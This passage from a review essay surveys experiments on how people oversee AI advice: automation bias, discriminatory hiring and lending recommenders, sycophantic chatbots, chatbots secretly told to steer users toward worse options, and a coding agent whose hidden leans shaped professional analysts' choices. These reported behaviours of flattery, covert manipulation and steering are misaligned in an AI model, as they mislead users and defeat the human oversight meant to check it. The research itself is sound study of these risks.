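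This result weakens the hope, raised by the screeners in Allegheny County, that people who learned a job before they were given a tool can catch its errors. Being able to do the task unaided may be necessary for catching them, but it was not enough in this experiment. However, the participants had only a few minutes of practice, and nothing was at stake for a patient.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

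Written warnings, like those Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores, are another possible remedy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with the same tissue task. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, a general warning said that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

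| Experiment and group | People | Errors on critical samples with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

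In every experiment, the warned groups made fewer errors than the unwarned groups, but the overall benefit was clear only in the second. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people who never had its help. In the second and third experiments combined, the warning reduced errors with the AI from about 32% to 24%, compared with 4% for people working alone.

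The third experiment does not establish that its warning reduced the bias people kept after the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning did, because unwarned participants then did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the relevant comparison is between the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly. Similarly, the advice to state an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy is plausible but not established, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

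Warnings did not reduce people's trust in correct recommendations, but the task was so easy that people hardly needed the recommendations. On harder tasks, warnings could reduce that trust. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

But clinicians do not follow every computer recommendation. Prescribing software displays an alert when a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or trigger an allergy, and doctors usually dismiss it. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts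 such as physicians.

One difference is the doctor's past experience with the system. An alert system that flags every possible drug interaction will often interrupt over a combination the patient has taken safely for years. After dozens of such alerts, a doctor has good reason to doubt the next one. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had the opposite experience, because the system's first ten suggestions were all correct. Doctors can also often check an alert against what they know about the patient, but they have less to check a diagnosis against when an X-ray is ambiguous.

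Drug alerts and suggested diagnoses also differ in timing. An alert appears after the doctor has decided what to prescribe, so following it means reopening the decision. A suggested diagnosis usually appears before the doctor has decided, and accepting it completes the decision. Dismissing the alert and accepting the diagnosis are each the easier choice, so a busy doctor could do both without holding different beliefs about the two machines.

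Even when doctors should override most alerts, they can override too many. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as changing a prescription needlessly, a doctor should override only alerts that are more than 90% likely to be wrong. A doctor who overrides almost everything out of habit would also override the few alerts that should be followed.

Apparent objectivity explains this contrast poorly. A drug alert applies the same fixed rule to every patient, so it is a purer example of mechanical objectivity than a neural network's reading of an X-ray. If doctors deferred to machines because they seem impartial and rule-bound, doctors would follow the alerts more readily than the diagnoses.

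## Recruiters and loan officers overseeing a discriminatory recommender

A doctor judging a drug alert or a suggested diagnosis is trying to treat the patient correctly. Recruiters and loan officers who use AI also have to make correct decisions, but in Europe they have a second duty, because the law relies on human overseers to stop AI systems from discriminating. Preventing discrimination can be harder than catching an error, because a discriminatory recommendation may be profitable for the overseer's employer.

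### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' leanings on workplace questions, notes that these include filtering and evaluating job candidates. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and limit the risks to fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output and choose not to use it, according to *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The Act also explicitly mentions automation bias.

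An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gaudeul and her co-authors at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people reject discriminatory recommendations when they are free to do so.

### Choosing between two applicants

To get real applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany each do two tasks in February 2023. The participants added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes, and they decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after an investment had turned it into 300 points. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would do well.

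In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how 706 human resources professionals and 705 bankers chose between these applicants that summer. Each participant saw 12 pairs and picked one person from each to hire or lend to. The screen showed the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

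About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a fair recommender, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a discriminatory one, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. Participants in this last group could see the recommender's preferences because the screen showed a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade. The researchers also told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

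### Little obedience and a changed outcome

Participants followed the two recommenders at similarly low rates. Even when a recommender rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Applicants | Bankers: average points repaid | Recruiters: average correct sums |
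|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the fair recommender | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Chosen with the discriminatory recommender | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Preferred by the fair recommender | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Preferred by the discriminatory recommender | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Participants who decided alone did no better than chance, and having a recommender did not help them, though they would have earned more by following its suggestions. The models were trained on the same 528 applicants they scored, so a real bank's recommender would probably predict less well. The table also shows that a recruiter who always followed the recommendations would have earned about 60 cents more with the discriminatory recommender than with the fair one, which is a reason an overseer might tolerate discrimination.

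Although participants ignored most of the advice, it changed which groups they chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair recommender and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The full report describes this reversal among male participants and a weaker effect among female participants.

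The full report also states that both recommenders reduced gender discrimination overall, because the discriminatory one counteracted an existing preference for women. An employer who checked only the gap in final decisions could therefore mistake a tool that marks women down for a fair one.

The results for nationality were less encouraging. The discriminatory recommender made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair recommender, which did not use nationality, left German participants' preference for Germans unchanged.

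### A fair tool in biased hands

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair recommender can make a biased person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the recruiter hires the man unless the woman seems at least two units better. A perfectly accurate and fair recommender would show that she is only one unit better, so the man would get the job. Without the recommender, the recruiter has to guess, and might hire the woman after mistakenly rating her at 8 and the man at 5.

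The experiment did not support this worry. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but Gaudeul and colleagues found no consistent difference in the strength of this link between participants with and without a recommender.

That result also weakens one of their conclusions. They write that participants followed the discriminatory recommender more often when it shared their preferences. But people who already prefer men will agree more often with a tool that prefers men, even if everyone gives its advice the same weight. Selective adherence would require them to give that advice extra weight, and the unchanged link is evidence against that.

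### Rating a discriminatory tool as fair

After making their choices, participants rated the recommender's fairness on a four-point scale. They rated the discriminatory recommender about as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had explained the difference between them. The gap was 0.14 points among recruiters and 0.03 among bankers, and neither was statistically significant.

Participants may have kept calling the machine fair after learning that it discriminated because it still seemed objective to them. Some may instead have meant by "fair" that it graded everyone by the same rules, or that gender was reasonable to consider when predicting performance.

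Participants who thought their recommender was fair did not follow it significantly more than those who thought it was unfair, and ratings of its accuracy did not predict who followed it either. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people defer to a recommender because they think it is fair or accurate, because participants seem to have had little insight into their own behaviour. How much they said they had relied on the recommender was unrelated to how often they followed it. Adherence was also so close to chance that there was little variation to explain.

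The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether participants would have treated a colleague's biased recommendations differently.

### The company's view of fairness

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals talked through similar choices. Several treated discrimination as a matter for their employer. One German banker said that it "depends on what our company policy says about it". Another objected to judging a recommendation from the applicant's side, saying, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

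Some interviewees said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. They cared about whether the tool served the employer, and a belief in its neutrality had little to do with their decision. With only 13 interviewees, all volunteers, the study cannot show how common this attitude is.

The participants did not want to give up their own judgment. They thought they were better than an AI at assessing an applicant's circumstances and interpreting an interview, but they said they needed clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. In the later workshops, bankers also wanted to learn whether past recommendations had turned out to be right. They had received little guidance or feedback of this kind from their employers or during the experiment.

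The researchers also held a workshop with 14 experts on fair AI. Some doubted that deleting gender and nationality makes a model fair, since other characteristics can stand in for them. For example, Amazon's software marked down CVs that mentioned women's clubs.

### Five CVs and a biased shortlist

People followed a biased recommender far more closely in the experiment that Wilson, Sim and colleagues reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). The 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring exercises. In each exercise, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

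All the candidates were men. Names and memberships, such as a seat on an Asian student association's committee, indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had 40 other people rate the work histories and used the histories with the most similar ratings, so race was the main systematic difference between candidates.

Each participant did one exercise without AI and one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderately biased recommendations either copied or reversed the preferences that Wilson and colleagues had measured in real language models. In the severe version, the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs and only non-white candidates for low-status jobs, or the other way round.

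| Recommendations | Share that favoured the preferred group | Participants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Equal rates for white and non-white candidates |
| Neutral | 50% | Equal rates |
| Moderately biased | 61–84%, depending on the job and groups | Close to the AI's rate |
| Severely biased | 100% | Preferred group about 90% of the time |

Wilson and colleagues found that participants followed the bias in whichever direction it ran. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) found that the direction affected how strongly people were influenced. In this related experiment, 782 people chose character traits for strangers from photographs, first alone and then with supposed AI recommendations. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Those that contradicted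 the stereotypes had less influence, though they still reversed people's original bias. People can therefore adopt a bias they don't already share, but biased advice can have more effect when it matches their prejudices.

Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before the exercises. These tests time how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories, and companies use them in training to make staff aware of unconscious associations. This one measured associations between race and social status. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that such tests may therefore help in hiring training.

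This gain is small compared with the effect of the recommendations. The test also seems to have pushed people away from stereotypes, which is different from making them sceptical of the AI. If a tool's bias ran against the stereotype, the same push could make people follow the tool's recommendations more.

### Why the results differ so much

The strongest recommendations moved choices about 40 percentage points from an even split in Wilson's experiment and about 5 in the Joint Research Centre's. The two measures are not identical, but that doesn't fully explain so large a difference.

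The candidates probably account for much of the difference between the studies. Wilson and colleagues had made the CVs equally good, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. Using the AI to break a single tie is reasonable, but the result is discriminatory if the AI always favours the same group. The Italian and German professionals, however, saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had their own opinions about those differences.

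Effort may also matter, since reading five CVs in four minutes is harder than comparing six short entries for two people. Wilson's participants, unlike the professionals, had no warning about the bias. But the warning probably doesn't explain the professionals' independence, because they ignored the fair recommender just as often.

Real recruiters face both situations. They can easily reject a weak candidate the software recommends. After removing the weak candidates, though, they often have to choose among people who look about equally good, and a biased recommender would have the most influence at that stage.

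### When oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws like the AI Act can do harm even when officials obey them. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

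Green bases his argument on evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. If so, requiring a human reviewer leaves a faulty tool unsafe while making it easier to adopt, because critics and legislators believe the reviewer will catch its mistakes. Green thinks an agency that expects its staff to override a tool frequently should improve the tool or stop using it.

Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a risk score partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

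Human review also gives an agency another way to defend a tool when people doubt its objectivity. Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker scoring algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would check.

The reviewer can then take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

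Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

### Authority, information and time

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions and overseers do better with authority, information and time. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, which Green mentions as an exception, Allegheny County's screeners had all three and caught many faulty scores. The later Dane County trial also gives some hope for human review, since the tool did not clearly beat the judge.

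Every participant in the two hiring experiments had the authority to reject any recommendation, but the bias still affected their choices. Neither team varied how much time participants had, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether more time would have helped.

Whether information helps overseers correct a biased tool depends on the kind of information. The Italian and German professionals knew that the recommender discriminated and could see how it graded each characteristic, which is more than most users of such tools know, but this did not protect the applicants. General warnings about errors had helped somewhat in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but there the right answer was visible on the screen. The researchers deliberately gave the recommender and the professionals the same data, so the professionals had no independent facts like those a screener hears in a phone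 call. The findings therefore do not refute the reply for overseers who have information that the tool lacks.

It also leaves out what overseers are trying to achieve. The Joint Research Centre paid participants for picking productive workers and reliable borrowers, but not for treating groups equally. The interviews suggest that many workplaces have similar priorities. An overseer with authority, information and time may use them to serve the employer. For Article 14 to work against discrimination, employers would also have to tell overseers that preventing discrimination is part of their job, and judge them on it.

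Even a committed overseer might not detect the bias from individual cases. Wilson's moderate recommender favoured its preferred group about 75% of the time on average, but each participant saw only one of its shortlists. An auditor could detect the bias from an employer's records of many choices. In 30 choices between equally qualified white and Black candidates, a fair recommender would have only about a 2% chance of favouring the white candidate more than 20 times, while one that favoured white candidates 75% of the time would pick them 22 or 23 times on average.

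An audit for discrimination would have to cover people's final decisions as well as the tool's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend this because German participants still favoured Germans when they used the fair recommender. Testing only the software would have missed that preference, and testing only the final decisions could have missed the discriminatory recommender's bias against women.

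## Chatbots that seem impartial while steering the user

The recommenders in the hiring experiments showed a grade or a shortlist. A chatbot also gives reasons and answers questions about them. It can discuss a dispute in language that sounds balanced and still endorse whatever the user, or the company that wrote its instructions, prefers.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. (This is Myra Cheng of Stanford, not the Cheng who led the Allegheny County study.) Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers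 picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

The models in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) rarely told users outright that they were right. In one example, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Stanford suggests that users may not notice the flattery partly because the wording is neutral and academic.

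In a letter quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng objected that online comments may be a poor standard of comparison, because people flatter one another in ordinary life. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the experiment on charitable donations, partly answers this objection. In that experiment, the chatbot affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations and the human adviser in 47%.

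Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects users. In two, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either sided with them or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

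| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

However, the critical chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from unfair criticism rather than flattery, especially as nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts. On the other hand, the chats lasted only eight rounds, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* has found that sycophancy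 tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Some also called the flattering chatbot objective. The 2026 paper states that they did so "frequently", but that seems too strong. In the 2025 version, 7% of participants' written reflections on the flattering AI mentioned objectivity or a lack of bias, compared with 8% for the critical AI, and the difference was not significant. More people may have had this impression without writing it down. Participants seemed to find a chatbot that consistently took their side about as objective as one that consistently opposed them, which makes the similarity of the two figures more revealing than their size.

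A user who thinks a flattering adviser is impartial will read too much into its approval. Suppose half of the people who ask about a dispute are in the right, and a chatbot and a fair-minded stranger would each back 90% of those people. The stranger also backs 10% of the people in the wrong, while the chatbot backs 51% of them, as the models did on Reddit. A person the stranger backs then has a 90% chance of being in the right, compared with only 64% for a person the chatbot backs. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, an economic model of an AI with an incentive to please, describes a similar problem. Users who underestimate that incentive mistake the AI's efforts to please them for information. Those who allow for it avoid this mistake but still learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

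### The same flattery credited to a person

Cheng and colleagues' second experiment is close to a clean test of apparent objectivity. An AI wrote every reply in the same machine-like style, but the researchers told half of the participants that the reply came from another person. The advice was biased in a known direction, its wording was identical under both labels, and the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed.

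The label made no significant difference to how far participants thought they were in the right or to their willingness to make amends. But they rated the replies as better, and the adviser as more capable and more moral, when the replies were labelled as human. Musso's investors and Gaube's radiologists also thought less of the AI but followed it just as much.

Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. This is some of the most direct evidence for the critics' fear, but the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than varying it. Some participants may have called the adviser objective because they found its flattering reply convincing.

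The AI label did not make flattery more powerful overall, though it should have if seeming objective strengthens flattery and people see machines as more objective. Perhaps the AI's lower ratings for capability and morality cancelled out the gain from seeming objective. A simpler explanation is that participants responded to the text and paid little attention to its source. In the experiment on tone, flattery influenced participants about equally whether the reply was warm and chatty or detached and machine-like, which is also evidence against a neutral style making flattery more powerful.

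### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that pushed users towards a worse choice, whereas sycophantic chatbots push users towards what they already think. The study, which *PNAS* published in September 2026, had 233 participants, who each considered three everyday problems, giving 699 observations. Some participants chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

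Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One chatbot tried to help them, a second had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published paper, says the hidden instructions assigned 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one.

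The hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight, which sounds larger than the same change expressed in percentages. In the 2025 version, for example, participants with emotional problems switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases after talking to the neutral chatbot and in 42% after talking to the one with only a hidden aim. The percentage tripled, while the odds rose fivefold.

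Most participants still called the chatbots helpful, and few mentioned an ulterior motive, though the researchers had not asked about one.

| Chatbot | Helpful: products | Helpful: emotional problems | Ulterior motive mentioned: products | Ulterior motive mentioned: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

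The tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more effective, and they seem to have made people more suspicious when choosing products. A company would therefore not need a skilled manipulator to steer its customers, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the steering.

Chatbots with a hidden aim shifted participants' preferences by up to 38 percentage points for products and 20 for emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people may trust an AI's apparent objectivity too much in financial matters, but they did not test this. Participants who trusted AI more made somewhat worse product choices, but this link was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and general trust in AI is not the same as belief in its impartiality. Another explanation for the gap is that people could not check a chatbot's claims about an unfamiliar product, whereas they already knew something about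 quarrels with friends. All the choices were hypothetical, so people spending their own money might have been more careful.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A chatbot can also change whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

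In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with access to the AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

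Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People with the AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, while people without it declined 41% and got 27% right. Over six questions, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for people without it. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

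Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. More advanced models often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to good answers from chatbots had some reason to trust this one. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, and people might be just as reluctant to write "I don't know" after a stranger has given them an answer.

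### An assistant that is consistently wrong

If people trust a chatbot because it has usually been right, they should stop when it keeps being wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. The first two experiments also included a version that was right half the time. In the fifth discussion, the AI always disagreed with the participant.

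| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Persuaded on the fifth question: AI previously always right | Persuaded on the fifth question: AI previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

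People relied less on the bad assistant only when they learned the correct answers. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce its influence on how people answered the fifth question. Users who ask a chatbot about a career or a quarrel may never learn that its answers were bad.

After the assistant had been wrong four times, participants in the first experiment thought it about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9 out of 7) as that it had made honest mistakes (5.7). Despite this suspicion, 61% adopted its final answer, though many were so unsure that they might have switched anyway.

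Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer. The hint persuaded 17% of them on the final question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The hint was explicitly labelled as AI, while the instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor", so the label is unlikely to explain why the conversations persuaded more people.

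Giving reasons also made an AI more influential on moral questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. A supposed AI gave answers that most people there would reject. It influenced participants considerably more when it added a sentence or two of justification, such as minimising harm (*d* = 0.80). With these reasons, it influenced them nearly as much as six actors who all gave the same answer on a video call. Appealing to a general principle may sound impartial, but it is also an argument, and the experiment could not separate the effect of sounding impartial from the effect of the argument.

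### Comparisons with a human adviser

Testing whether a chatbot's apparent objectivity makes people defer to it requires a comparison with a human adviser. Sabour's and Marcoccia's experiments didn't include one, and neither did Jones's first three. These experiments show that a chatbot can mislead people, but not that it misled them more easily because it was a machine.

| Study | Human comparison | Same wording from both? | Did participants know the source? | Greater influence |
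|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Human label on AI text | Yes | They saw a label, sometimes false | No clear difference |
| Venerina and colleagues | Six actors | No | They believed they did | About equal |
| Jones and colleagues, experiment 4 | Another participant | No | No | AI |
| Maier and colleagues | Another participant | No | Yes, though some doubted it | No clear difference |

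In Jones's fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, so a label can't explain the gap. Most of those talking to the AI guessed that it was one, which might have contributed, but its messages were also about four times as long as the human ones. About half of the people with a human adviser wrongly thought they had an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as those who correctly guessed that their adviser was human. This suggests that believing the adviser was a machine added little, although participants had formed the belief themselves and the groups were small.

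Maier and colleagues told people truthfully whether they were talking to ChatGPT or a person, then had them decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the person and much more rational (5.8 against 4.5 out of 7), on a scale that included being objective and considering all the facts. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was significant.

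These ratings are the reverse of those in Cheng's experiment, where people preferred advice labeled as human. This is probably because Cheng's participants read identical text, while the chatbot in Maier's experiment wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave reasons more often. It may have seemed rational because of what it wrote rather than because it was a machine.

The donation result is also weaker evidence against steering than it appears, because the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same donation. When they named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, outside any conversation with a participant, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An auditor who tested only those direct answers would have expected the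 chatbot to press donors to give everything away.

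## Expert analysts with a leaning AI agent, and the lesson for overseers

Most of the people whom chatbots misled in those experiments had no special knowledge of the question, so professionals should be harder to steer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts and Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published the trial in October 2026.

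### Choices settled by coin flips

The analysts practised causal inference, estimating the effects of programmes or treatments. Their experience varied. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) ("A real-life 'mental seal'!"), reports that 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years in the job. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

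Their client was an imaginary farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It would extend the service if the service raised productivity by about 3–4%, but it had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

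| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give big producers more weight | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

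For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Another flip set its lean on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise its preferred option when the analysis reached that choice and to make the best honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

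Across the four choices, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If 86% of analysts pick an option when the agent favours it and 14% pick it when the agent favours the alternative, the agent's lean makes a difference of 72 percentage points. The researchers also estimated the difference at 72 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

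In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had formed one, so it often did not have to change anyone's mind. In the 38 cases where the analyst had stated a preference first, they still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent then argued against two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst told it to use its own recommendation.

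The lean on the final recommendation had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But by then the estimate was already above or below the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Someone who reviewed only the recommendation would have missed the stages where the agent had most of its influence.

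### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without being able to reread the conversation. 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every lean were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had departed from at least one (73).

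This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because people who are asked why they chose a measure usually give a reason rather than name whoever suggested it. The analysts might have treated a colleague's argument the same way, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a manager who read these explanations could not have told which choices came from the agent, and would probably have taken the analyst's signature as proof of independent judgment.

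### Fewer serious flaws, and a shared lean

Analyses done with the agent were also less likely to have serious flaws in method or code. Blind reviewers found such flaws in 3 of the 50 analyses done with it (6%), compared with 6 of the 11 done without AI (55%). A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 times. The analyses done without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. However, 新智元 describes the 11 analysts as having chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits.

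Removing the agent could therefore replace a lean with outright mistakes. That would be worse for a single client, because both options in each of the four choices were reasonable. The rule that an override helps only when the recommendation is probably wrong gives no guidance here, since neither option was wrong.

The harm comes when many teams use the same agent. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray") reports their warning that a shared default could create a false consensus. If two teams make the four choices independently, with even odds on every option, they will agree on all four about 6% of the time. If each team instead follows the same agent's preference 86% of the time on each choice, that figure rises to about 33%. A reader who saw two matching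 analyses might think the second had confirmed the first.

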